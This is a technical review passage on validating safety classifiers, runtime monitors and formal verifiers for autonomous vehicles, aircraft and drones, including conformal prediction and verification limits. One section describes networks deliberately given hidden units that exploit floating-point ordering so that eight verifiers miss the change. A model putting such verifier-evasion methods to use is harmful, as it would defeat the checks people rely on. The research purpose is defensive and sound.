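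Failures are harder to find in a commercial system because it fails less often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied two directed methods to the planning software of a self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose noise that leads to a collision, and rewards it for choosing noise that is likely to occur. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on noise patterns, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats.

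| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Stress testing produced far more collisions than diffusion-based sampling, but Warner and colleagues found it susceptible to mode collapse, in which all the failures follow a similar pattern. The collisions from diffusion-based sampling were more varied and resulted from much more probable noise. Some 280 collisions of one type could easily be less useful for training a classifier than nine of several types, because they cover only one way of doing harm.

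In four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, the truck could have avoided the crash only by braking harder than it physically can. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. If all nine are given the same label, a classifier trained on them would learn to predict collisions whether or not the planner could have prevented them. The close pairs in Litton and colleagues' search are one way to keep unavoidable collisions out of the training data.

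Other recent work tries to widen the conditions in which the search takes place. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) states that diffusion-based failure sampling assumes a fixed starting situation, and instead trains a model to generate failures from any given state of the traffic. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) addresses failures that need both an unusual environment and an unusual sequence of events. If each occurs once in 1,000 runs, a method that samples them separately encounters both together once in a million runs. DiffTilt learns their joint distribution and steers the sampling towards dangerous combinations. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that users generally choose which features of a scenario may vary without drawing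 directly on crash records. If they leave out road friction, for example, the search cannot discover that it matters.

### What directed search does to the statistics

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Success at one does not imply success at the others. The truck collided in 94.6% of the runs with stress testing, but this does not estimate how often it would collide on the road. The 2,000 random runs without a collision give an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the probability of a collision per run under the same noise model.

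The same problem affects a classifier's miss rate. Suppose that in service 60% of harmful runs are sudden cut-ins and 40% are slow drifts out of lane. A directed search returns 990 cut-ins and 10 drifts. The classifier flags every cut-in but misses 5 of the 10 drifts. Its miss rate on the search results is 0.5%, but if it also misses half of the drifts in service, its miss rate there will be 20%.

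Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by its probability in service divided by its probability in the search. Drifts make up 40% of harmful runs in service but 1% of those in the search, so each drift has a weight of 40. The five misses then count as 200 out of 1,000, which gives the correct 20%. But if the search had returned 1,000 cut-ins and no drifts, there would be no misses to weight. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 0.3% for the miss rate, when the true rate was still 20%.

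Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that an omission of this kind can go undetected. In their example, a system fails when a quantity with a standard normal distribution is very high or very low. For illustration, suppose it fails at 3 or above and at −2 or below. The true failure probability is 0.0241, mostly from the low side. An engineer who knows only about the high side draws 10,000 samples from a normal distribution centred on 3. The chance that any of them falls to −2 or below is about 0.3%, so the weighted estimate is about 0.00135, roughly 18 times too low. The usual check, measuring how much the weighted samples vary, does not reveal the error. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method carries this risk when it is used to estimate probabilities. Litton and colleagues use it only to collect examples, but their search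 could overlook a region of failures in the same way.

Arief and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses a classifier to learn which conditions lead to failure. The classifier misses no failures under an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which is roughly that making any input more extreme in its dangerous direction never turns a failure into a success. A condition that is no worse in any respect than a known safe run must then be safe too, and the classifier labels only such conditions safe. It may raise many false alarms, but the resulting estimate of the failure probability errs on the high side.

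If the assumption held, this would supply the evidence that a learned property needs, but emergent behaviour often violates the assumption. For the self-driving vehicle that got stuck in an intersection, low speed limited the steering, so neither driving faster nor driving slower was consistently more dangerous.

Dietrich and colleagues protect against omissions by continuing to draw some runs from the conditions of use. A share α of the runs comes from the region where a learned model expects failures, and the rest come from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). The usual binomial limits, including 3/n, do not apply to weighted runs, so the researchers derive a replacement. With a confidence of 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

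Z̄ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

N is the number of runs. Each run has a value equal to its weight if it fails and zero otherwise. Z̄ is the average of these values, and V is their variance. Engineers could apply the formula to a classifier by counting a run as a failure when it is harmful but the classifier does not flag it.

If no run fails, the first two terms are zero. With half of the runs directed, the limit at 95% confidence is then about 17/N, nearly six times as high as the 3/N from purely random runs. Directing the search helps only if some runs fail, because a good search then reduces the variance.

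Dietrich and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated drone that had to stay between two heights. The true failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs, 15% of them directed, their limit was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from random runs alone. The learned region missed some failures, but the 85% of runs drawn from the ordinary distribution could still find them.

To calculate the weights, engineers need to know how likely each condition is in service. In the drone test, the researchers chose that distribution themselves. Measuring the noise of real sensors is expensive and specific to each set of hardware, so Warner and colleagues instead assumed noise as large as a safety requirement would permit, with a standard deviation that grows with distance. They argued that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable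 for the kind of position errors they modelled, but it does not cover other errors, such as a camera failing to detect the other vehicle.

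## Distribution shift between the observed and the fielded system

Every limit on a classifier's miss rate, including the 3/n rule, assumes that runs in service come from the same distribution as the test runs. The fielded system often differs from the one its engineers observed. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, warns that machines may show unexpected and emergent behaviour when they move from simulation to a real environment. This move can therefore create new kinds of harm and make the classifier worse at recognising them.

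### What can change after training

Three things can change once engineers have trained the classifier: the environment, the system itself, and the standard by which people judge harm.

| Change | Example | Classifier | Engine's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The aircraft meets stronger gusts than in any training run | May be outdated | Outdated, unless it already allows such gusts |
| System | Engineers retrain the pitch controller, or a new type of drone joins the swarm | May be outdated | Outdated, because it describes the old system |
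| Standard of harm | The airline decides that even a gentle oscillation is unacceptable | Outdated | Still correct |

Whether a new environment or controller makes the classifier outdated depends on the runs it produces. The classifier may still score runs correctly if a retrained controller only settles a little faster, but its scores are unreliable if the controller produces a kind of motion that no training run contained.

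A classifier can also misclassify readings that resemble its training data. The classifier in the pitch study, for example, does not receive the aircraft's mass. If an operator starts to carry much heavier loads, a series of readings that used to precede a smooth return to the set point may precede a growing oscillation.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, describe such changes in terms of probability. A digital twin is a virtual model that data from a physical system keep up to date, and that guides decisions about the system. For readings x and a true label y,

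P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Stronger gusts change P(x), which is how often each set of readings occurs. A stricter comfort standard changes P(y | x), the label that belongs to a given set of readings, even if the flights stay the same. Chen and colleagues call a change in P(y | x) concept drift. Heavier loads can change both P(x) and P(y | x) at once.

### Retraining the classifier changes the property

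Labelling new runs and retraining an outdated classifier, as the seventh step of Raman and Jeppu's workflow requires, changes the property itself, because the classifier is part of it. In the rule □(timer > 200 → c > 0.3), c is the output of one particular network. After retraining, c stands for a different function, even though the formula looks the same.

The engine may have proved that R ∩ F = ∅, where R is the set of behaviours the model can reach and F is the set the old classifier flags. If the retrained classifier flags a different set, F′, the old proof still applies only if F′ lies inside F, meaning that the new classifier flags nothing the old one did not. Engineers usually retrain a classifier because it missed something, so they want F′ to contain behaviours outside F. For example, a gentle oscillation that used to score 0.35 might now score 0.10, which is low enough to be flagged.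 The new property forbids this oscillation, but the old proof did not rule it out.

Retraining can also remove flags. A growing oscillation that used to score 0.25 might now score 0.40, because the network adjusted to the new examples and got worse on the old ones. Chen and colleagues list this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, among the risks of updating a neural network in service. Engineers can guard against it by keeping every confirmed counterexample and scoring it again after each retraining, which takes little computation because it needs no new search.

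Another way to limit the damage is to keep the old classifier and train a second one on the new harm. The property then forbids any run that either classifier flags. If the system model has not changed, the old proof still covers the first classifier, and the engine only has to check the second. However, false alarms accumulate. Two classifiers that each flag 0.5% of acceptable behaviours could together flag up to 1%, and one reachable false alarm is enough to prevent a proof.

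When the system itself changes, R changes too, so neither measure keeps the old proof valid. Raman and Jeppu already found a proof of stability too demanding for one controller and one classifier, and every change to either would require a new proof.

Chen and colleagues describe a safer way to deploy an updated model. Engineers update an "idle" copy while a "live" copy stays in use, and the idle copy replaces the live one only after passing its checks on new data. Chen and colleagues criticise systems that deploy an updated model immediately on the assumption that it has improved. For a learned property, the checks could include rerunning the verification engine. Even then, as they point out, the model may not stay accurate as conditions change.

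### A classifier that shares the controller's inputs

In the pitch study, the classifier receives the same five signals as the neural controller. Raman and Jeppu present this as an advantage because the aircraft needs no extra sensors. The classifier also does not use any information about how the controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without redesigning the classifier's inputs. They may still have to retrain the classifier, though, because its training data came from runs of earlier controllers.

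The drawback is that one faulty signal can mislead both networks. Suppose the pitch sensor reads 3 degrees too low and the set point is 5 degrees. A controller that settles exactly on its target holds the measured angle at 5 degrees, while the true angle is 8. The error signal comes from the measured angle, so it is zero. The classifier receives a steady angle, no error and no pitch rate, as it would in a perfect flight. The angle of attack comes from a different sensor, but it helps only if the classifier has learned what angle of attack to expect.

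Correct but unfamiliar signals can cause the same problem. A heavily loaded aircraft in thin air may produce readings unlike any in the training data of either the controller or the classifier. The controller is then most likely to misbehave when the classifier's score is least reliable. If each network fails in 1% of conditions, both fail together in 0.01% of conditions when their failures are independent, but in 1% when they fail in the same conditions.

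*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that known guarantees for runtime monitors assume that the monitor's estimation error is zero or random, so they do not cover inputs that an attacker has corrupted.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem during formal verification, because the model contains both the true and the measured pitch angle. They can let the engine choose a sensor error, then feed the faulty reading to the controller and the true angle to the classifier. The engine can then find runs in which the faulty sensor causes harm that the classifier recognises. If the classifier also receives the faulty reading, the engine may report no violation even though it has searched runs with the fault. The true angle is not available on the real aircraft, so an onboard monitor would need a second, independent sensor.

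### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector could warn engineers when the classifier's inputs no longer resemble its training data. Some of the detectors Chen and colleagues describe track the model's errors, but errors may grow only after the distribution has changed, and engineers can't calculate them until they know the true outcomes. Others compare new inputs with a stored sample of old ones, which can reveal a change before errors appear but takes more computation when there are many signals.

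*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) states that passive statistical monitoring often misses complex changes in many dimensions. This could happen in the pitch study, where the nine planned runs included a slow speed, a heavy load and thin air, but never all three together. A detector that checks one quantity at a time would accept an aircraft with all three. The 2026 paper recommends simulating plausible changes before deployment to measure how well the classifier copes, then continuing with statistical monitoring in service.

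Detectors can also react when nothing unusual has happened to the system. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a detector monitoring a model of a 3D-printing process that signalled a change at time step 4,871, although the researchers had introduced no new disturbance. The nozzle rises as the part grows, and it had moved beyond the conditions in most of the data used for the model's latest update. The alarm was still useful because updating the model again improved its predictions, but the detector cannot distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

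Emergent behaviour poses a more basic problem because it may involve no unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues note that feedback between components can produce unexpected behaviour even when each component operates within its validated range. For example, when the self-driving vehicle stuttered in the middle of an intersection, its low speed, limited steering and sudden braking were all normal for the parts concerned. Detectors on the individual parts could have flagged nothing while the vehicle blocked traffic.

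Chen and colleagues argue that when components affect one another, evidence about each component does not guarantee how the whole system will behave. The risk grows when several components learn at once, because each update can change how they interact. Chen and colleagues propose monitoring these interactions, but present this as an open research question, not a tested method.

A detector that covers measurements of the whole system could notice some unfamiliar interactions. Like any anomaly detector, it could still raise false alarms and miss common kinds of harm. An alarm is a good reason to examine the run more closely, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the classifier's score is right.

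### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the method behind Mootz and colleagues' cautious thresholds, guarantees how often a threshold will work on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a classifier that gives harmful runs low scores, as in the pitch study, the procedure is:

1. Choose a permitted miss rate, α.
2. Collect n harmful runs that played no part in training, and record the classifier's score for each. These are the calibration scores.
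3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag every new run that scores at or below that value.

With 99 harmful runs and a permitted miss rate of 5%, k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.42, the threshold is 0.42.

This works because a new harmful run, if it arose in the same way as the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If it takes one of the first 95, it scores at or below the threshold and the classifier flags it, so the probability of a flag is 95%.

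The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally probable. This is weaker than requiring the runs to be independent and drawn from the same distribution, but it fails if the 99 calibration runs come from a simulator and the new one comes from a real aircraft that behaves differently.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. If the scores are independent, about one set in twenty gives a threshold so low that the classifier catches fewer than 91% of harmful runs.

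The guarantee also depends on which runs the engineers use for calibration. If they use a mixture of harmful and acceptable runs, it covers the mixture as a whole and not each class separately. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful and a method classifies 95% of all runs correctly. Its 500 mistakes could include all 100 harmful runs, in which case it would classify about 96% of the acceptable runs correctly but miss every harmful one. The procedure above avoids this by calibrating only on harmful runs, but its guarantee is still an average over all kinds of harm, and it needs harmful runs that somebody has already recognised.

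Conformal prediction works well when its assumption holds. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) calibrates a monitor on 1,066 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and tests it on 567 others. The monitor calculates a lower limit on how well a scene satisfies a requirement. This limit should be correct at least 90% of the time, and it met that target for every requirement. But the researchers drew both sets of scenes at random from the same part of the data, so the test did not include a shift to a new city or season.

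*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. A neural network estimated the position and orientation of a spacecraft from images, and conformal prediction surrounded each estimate with a region that should contain the true orientation 90% of the time. This worked for simulated images like those used for calibration. For one version of the network, however, the regions contained the true orientation only 9–13% of the time on one set of real images and 21–27% on another. To restore 90% coverage on the worse set, the regions would have to be five to six times as wide. Each would then hold about 78% of all possible orientations, which would do very little to narrow down where the spacecraft is pointing.

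### Guarantees that allow for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction still gives a coverage guarantee under distribution shift if engineers can bound the shift. One common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if this distance is at most ε, coverage falls by at most ε. A threshold that caught 95% of harmful runs before a shift of 0.02 therefore catches at least 93% afterwards.

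Engineers can compensate in advance by choosing a higher rank:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉

With 99 calibration runs and a permitted miss rate of 5%, allowing for a shift of up to 0.02 moves the threshold from the 95th smallest score to the 97th. Allowing for a shift of 0.04 moves it to the 99th, which is the highest. A shift of 0.05 or more would require at least the 100th smallest score, which does not exist, so the only safe choice is to flag everything. Collecting more runs does not help, because once the shift is as large as the permitted miss rate, the required rank exceeds the number of runs, however many there are.

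Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested this approach on a simulated drone swarm. In one experiment, five drones flew among 14 obstacles, and one of them had to stay above a minimum height, keep clear of the obstacles and reach its goal in time. After 50 time steps, a neural network predicted the rest of the flight, up to step 120, and the monitor calculated the predicted flight's safety margin.

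The researchers recorded how far such predictions overstated the margin in 500 calibration flights. The monitor subtracts a cautious estimate of this error from each new prediction. The true margin should then be at least as large as the corrected prediction in 80% of flights.

The reference speed was 6 in the calibration flights and 5.9 in the test flights. Zhao and colleagues estimated the resulting shift at 0.172. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 401st smallest of the 500 errors, whereas the robust formula uses the 487th. They repeated the experiment 50 times with 100 test flights each, and the robust monitor's results were centred above the 80% target. The ordinary method fell short of 80% in a further experiment, in which the drones also had to stay in contact with an observer on the ground.

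These results support the theory, but they also show that the method can handle only a small shift. A change in speed of less than 2% used up 0.172 of the 0.2 available, and a slightly larger shift would have left the monitor without any useful bound. The spacecraft network's coverage fell from about 90% to at most 13% on the worse set of images, so the shift was at least about 0.77, far beyond the limit set by its permitted error rate of 0.10.

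High coverage does not make a monitor useful either. Zhao and colleagues also compared three prediction networks in single trials with a coverage target of 70%. The least accurate network had the highest coverage, 87%, because its large errors led to a very cautious correction. The other two reached 78% and 69%.

The method depends on the value of ε, which its user must supply. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from 500 flights of the changed swarm by comparing the distributions of prediction errors before and after the change and taking the largest of three estimates. They did this to validate the method, and they acknowledge that in practice ε is often not known exactly, so engineers treat it as a setting. A team that had 500 flights from the fielded swarm could calibrate on them directly and would not need ε, while a team without such flights would have to guess how different the fielded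 swarm will be. For a threshold based on harmful runs, ε must also bound the shift among harmful runs, and the fielded system may not have produced any yet.

Some methods replace the single number with another assumption. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) assumes that the distribution of a model's errors changes gradually as the system moves away from the calibration conditions. This is reasonable for many physical effects, but emergent behaviour can start abruptly. The vehicle in the intersection might complete its turn at one speed and get stuck at a slightly lower one. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) use a generative model to help a planner handle changed surroundings, and robust conformal prediction to allow for the difference between the generated data and the real distribution. They report safe planning under several shifts in a simulator, but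 the guarantee still depends on a limit on that difference.

It is often better to collect some calibration data from the real system. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes a robot-failure detector trained in simulation and calibrated on physical runs. This detector outperformed one trained on real runs, which took more resources to train. The test included new objects, tasks and lighting, so it was more demanding than a random split of one data set. When a system's failures are dangerous, however, engineers cannot easily collect enough real examples of them.

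### When the desired behaviour changes

Data on how a system behaves cannot show that people now want it to behave differently. Raman and Murugesan studied how the members of a system of systems might adapt to such a change. Their example is a power grid that includes microgrids, which are local networks with their own generators and loads. One microgrid has a solar array and a diesel generator, and another has a wind turbine and a battery.

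Each microgrid contains a reinforcement learning agent that repeatedly chooses a number between 0 and 1 as its action and receives a reward or a penalty. The desired range of actions comes from a matrix that relates each microgrid's measures of effectiveness to those of the whole grid.

In the first scenario, a new microgrid joins the grid. Its agent earns a reward of 200 or more for actions between 0.1 and 0.4 and a penalty of 100 for actions below 0.1. In the second, the desired range of actions for an existing microgrid moves from 0.2–0.6 to 0.59–0.9, with almost no overlap. The agent now receives the penalty for actions below 0.3, including those from 0.2 to 0.3 that were previously in the desired range. The researchers tried the second scenario with a higher reward for the new range (200 instead of 150) and with a lower one (50).

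The agents adapted faster when the new range overlapped the old one or differed from it only moderately. They did not adapt to drastic changes within a reasonable number of training episodes, which Raman and Murugesan report as a limitation of the framework.

The experiment studied agents, not classifiers, so it doesn't show how much retraining a classifier would need after a similar change. But in both cases, people first have to notice that the standard has changed and then express the new one as rewards for the agents or labels for the classifier.

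Adaptation also makes formal verification harder. A new standard of harm would normally leave the engine's model of the system correct, but if the agents change their behaviour to meet it, the model becomes outdated too. Engineers would have to stop the agents from learning, update the model, relabel the runs, retrain the classifier and run the engine again. If the agents keep learning in the meantime, the engine's verdict may not apply to the grid's current behaviour.

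## Soundness and computational limits of the verification engine

Even if a classifier recognised every harmful run, the engine's verdict could be wrong. The verdict also depends on the system model, the length of the search and the engine's arithmetic, and a fault in any of these can hide a violation. The calculation is often too large for the engine to reach a verdict.

### What the system model leaves out

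A model of a physical system rarely includes everything the real system can do, because engineers simplify it to make the search possible.

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, verified networks that tell the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft approaches. Their model treats each aircraft as a point that moves at a constant speed v with a heading ψ, which changes at the turn rate u:

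ẋ = v·cos ψ, ẏ = v·sin ψ, ψ̇ = u

The networks give new advice every two seconds, and the modelled aircraft immediately turns at the advised rate. The researchers proved that the two aircraft stay safely apart in all ten of their scenarios. They consider the model simplified but reasonable.

The proof does not cover the time a real pilot takes to react. An aircraft that flies at 800 feet per second and turns at 3 degrees per second moves about 7,600 feet sideways in 20 seconds, but only about 4,500 feet if the turn starts five seconds late. The required horizontal separation is 500 feet, so a delay of this size could matter a great deal in a close encounter. The modelled networks also receive exact positions and speeds, whereas the original system uses uncertain sensor estimates.

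Converting equations of motion into time steps can change a system's behaviour too. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems with neural controllers. The discrete-time versions of its test problems use forward Euler integration, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step:

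x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt

One test problem is a cart on a spring, which must stay within 2 units of its centre for 20 seconds. Without its controller, the cart would oscillate at a constant amplitude of about 0.9. With steps of 0.1 seconds, forward Euler makes the amplitude grow to about 2.5, so an engine would report a violation that the real cart cannot produce.

The backward Euler method has the opposite effect, which is more dangerous for a proof. If the real swings doubled about every 17 seconds, they would slowly die away in the model. An engine could then correctly prove that the model is stable although the cart is not.

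### Checks that stop after a fixed time

A bounded check gives no information about what happens after its last step. Suppose an aircraft's nose oscillates by 0.5 degrees and the oscillation doubles every 10 seconds. After 2 seconds it is only 0.57 degrees, which a 2-second check would probably accept, but after 40 seconds it is 8 degrees.

The competition's test problems have similar limits. In one, a car with a neural controller follows another car that suddenly brakes, and the tools check that the distance stays safe for 5 seconds. According to the competition's equations, the leading car is still moving at about 70% of its original speed at the end of those 5 seconds.

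If it kept braking, it would take roughly another 11 seconds to stop, and a collision in that time would not count as a violation.

Longer checks require more computation. The property in Raman and Jeppu's pitch study uses a timer that has to pass 200 frames, and a 40-second check would cover 4,000. According to MathWorks' Simulink Design Verifier documentation, *Analyze and Resolve Undecided Objective Statuses*, each timer value corresponds to a different state, so long timers can greatly enlarge the search.

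Some methods avoid the time limit. The systematic review *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes one that uses an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every starting state and no harmful state, and that the system cannot leave in a single step. If such a set exists, the system never leaves it, so the engine has to check only one step, but the set is hard to find.

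### Approximations and undecided results

Simulink Design Verifier, the engine in the pitch study, simplifies some models before it analyses them. MathWorks' *Approximations During Model Analysis* lists several changes:

- The engine replaces some floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers normally use, with exact fractions. It then ignores rounding errors and the largest and smallest values that a computer can store.
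- It replaces the curved surfaces of some two-dimensional lookup tables with flat planes.
- It may approximate a loop in the program if it cannot find a limit on the number of repetitions.

A proof about the simplified model may not hold for the original. When the engine relies on an approximated loop, it reports the property as "valid under approximation" instead of "valid". Its report also lists every approximation, and MathWorks advises users to review the results carefully if there are any.

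Approximations can also affect counterexamples. In an example from MathWorks' *Understanding Result Approximations*, the engine treats 1/3 and 2/3 as exact fractions. But in simulation, the value that controls a switch is not exactly zero for one of the inputs, so the switch does not select the expected signal. The engine leaves the result undecided.

"Undecided" can mean several things, and engineers need to respond to them differently.

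| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Undecided | The analysis reached its time limit, or the user stopped it. |
| Undecided due to stubbing | The model contains a block that the engine cannot analyse. |
| Undecided due to nonlinearities | The model contains arithmetic that the engine cannot handle precisely. |
| Undecided with counterexample | The engine found a possible violation, but its approximations leave the result uncertain. |
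| Undecided due to runtime error | The counterexample causes an error when the simulator runs it. |
| Undecided possibly due to long counterexample | A design error would take an impractically long run to demonstrate. The engine gives only the minimum length. |

Stubbing means that the engine ignores what a block does and lets its output take any value. MathWorks gives the exponential function as an example of a block that the engine may stub. This could affect a classifier whose score comes from a sigmoid, a smooth function that turns any number z into a score between 0 and 1:

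c = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the engine stubs the exponential, it loses the connection between the aircraft's motion and the score c, so it cannot prove that c stays above 0.3. When the sigmoid is the last step, engineers can avoid this by removing it and checking its input z instead, because c is above 0.3 exactly when z is above ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85.

The aircraft model can also contain arithmetic that the engine does not support. According to MathWorks' *Logical Operations*, the engine does not support floating-point multiplication unless one operand is constant. A trained network's weights are constant, so the engine supports multiplying them by the network's inputs. But aerodynamic force depends on air density times speed squared, which is a product of variables if the engine may choose both. Fixing them simplifies the arithmetic but limits the proof to one flight condition. MathWorks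 suggests restricting an input to a few discrete values. This works well for generating tests, but a proof for speeds of 80%, 100% and 120% would not cover 90%.

### Neural networks in a feedback loop

In the pitch study, the engine has to follow the loop of controller, aircraft and classifier for every permitted starting state at once.

Many networks consist of piecewise-linear units, which output max(0, x). Such a unit is easy to analyse if x is always positive or always negative. For example, a unit might have x = 2e − q, where e is the pitch error and q is the pitch rate. If e lies between 1 and 2 and q lies between 0 and 1, x lies between 1 and 4, so the unit outputs x. If e can be as low as 0, x lies between −1 and 4, so the engine must consider one case in which the unit outputs x and another in which it outputs zero.

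With k undecided units, there are up to 2ᵏ cases at each step. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 cases in one step and about 10¹⁵ over five steps. Over the 200 frames of the pitch study, the maximum would be 2²⁰⁰⁰ cases, a number with 603 digits. Engines can rule out large groups of cases without examining each one. But as Sasaki and colleagues note, verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very rapid growth in worst-case running time.

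The curve of a smooth unit, such as one that computes tanh x, cannot be split into a finite number of straight pieces. An engine can instead enclose the curve between two straight lines. For x between 0 and 1, the closest pair of parallel lines around tanh x is about 0.08 apart. The engine must allow for any output between the lines, including values the unit never produces. Splitting the range in half reduces the widest gap to about 0.02 but gives the engine two cases to check.

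These allowances can accumulate from step to step. Suppose a controller halves an aircraft's deviation at every step:

x(k + 1) = x(k) − 0.5·x(k)

If the deviation starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. A simple interval calculation treats the two terms on the right as unrelated, so it subtracts a number between −0.5 and 0.5 from a number between −1 and 1 and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true deviation is at most 0.001, but the calculated limit is about 58. The calculation is sound because it includes every real behaviour, but its limit is too loose to prove that the aircraft settles.

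Better engines keep track of how the quantities depend on one another. In seven of the ten aircraft scenarios, an earlier interval method could verify only 75% of the area considered. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified all of it with star sets, which represent groups of states more precisely.

Closed-loop proofs are possible, at least for small networks and simplified physics. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied networks with five hidden layers of 30 neurons each. The networks gave the same advice as the original lookup table in 94.4% of its states, and small changes to their inputs could sometimes change the advice. Even so, the researchers showed that an aircraft following the advice could not collide in their model. This is a good reason to verify the whole loop, since later advice can correct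 an earlier mistake.

### From the verified network to the deployed one

A network can also behave differently on the computer that runs it. Most engines reason about exact numbers, while computers round. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so the order of a calculation matters:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Rounding can undermine a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents techniques that found unsound results from two verifiers. A year later, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the solvers that some verifiers use.

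Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier can avoid such errors and still be wrong about the deployed network. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network with exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs a real computer produces. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic solves the problem only if the deployed network uses exact arithmetic too.

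To demonstrate this, they added hidden units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The units detect the precision or the order of the computer's additions and make the network give wrong answers under particular conditions. One altered network, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it received them one at a time. When it received the same images in groups of ten, its accuracy was 98.11%, because the computer added the numbers in a different order.

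The researchers then gave their altered networks to eight verifiers. None detected the change that depended on precision or the hardest of the three that depended on order. This hardest change never caused wrong answers in the eight computing environments they tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still find it, because engineers can rarely list every order a complex system might use.

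This is strong evidence against claims of practical soundness, but it does not show that ordinary networks often change this much, because Szász and colleagues designed theirs to exploit the gap. In an honestly trained classifier, rounding would be more likely to matter when a score is very close to the threshold.

Engineers can protect against small differences with a safety margin. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a way to prove a limit on how much a network's output can change when the network is converted to less precise numbers for a small device. If the pitch classifier's score could change by at most 0.02, a proof that the original score stays above 0.32 would show that the converted score stays above 0.30. The converted controller would need separate treatment, because small changes in its commands alter the aircraft's later states.

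Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect such a verifier to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. These assumptions may be easier to meet on a dedicated flight computer than on a shared graphics processor.

### What current engines can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of test problems. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. That problem involved a single pass through the network, and the tools did not necessarily solve every case. A problem about the stability of a neural controller in a feedback loop used a network with only 275 parameters. The equations of motion in that problem came from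 another small network, trained to approximate the flight of a drone.

In the competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and lost 150 for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancelled 15 correct results. This discouraged guessing, but the organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. This rule could not reveal the mistake if every tool wrongly reported that a property held.

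The tools also differ in what a positive result guarantees. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling. When it reports that a property holds, its developer describes that result as high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Engineers who want a proof therefore need to know which method, as well as which tool, produced the result.

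Newcomb and Ochoa's review covers a wider range of methods, drawing on 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. It found that these studies focused on small or medium-sized networks. Many of the evaluations used small benchmarks from a single field and included no tests under real conditions. Only seven studies fully discussed their limitations, and another six did so in part.

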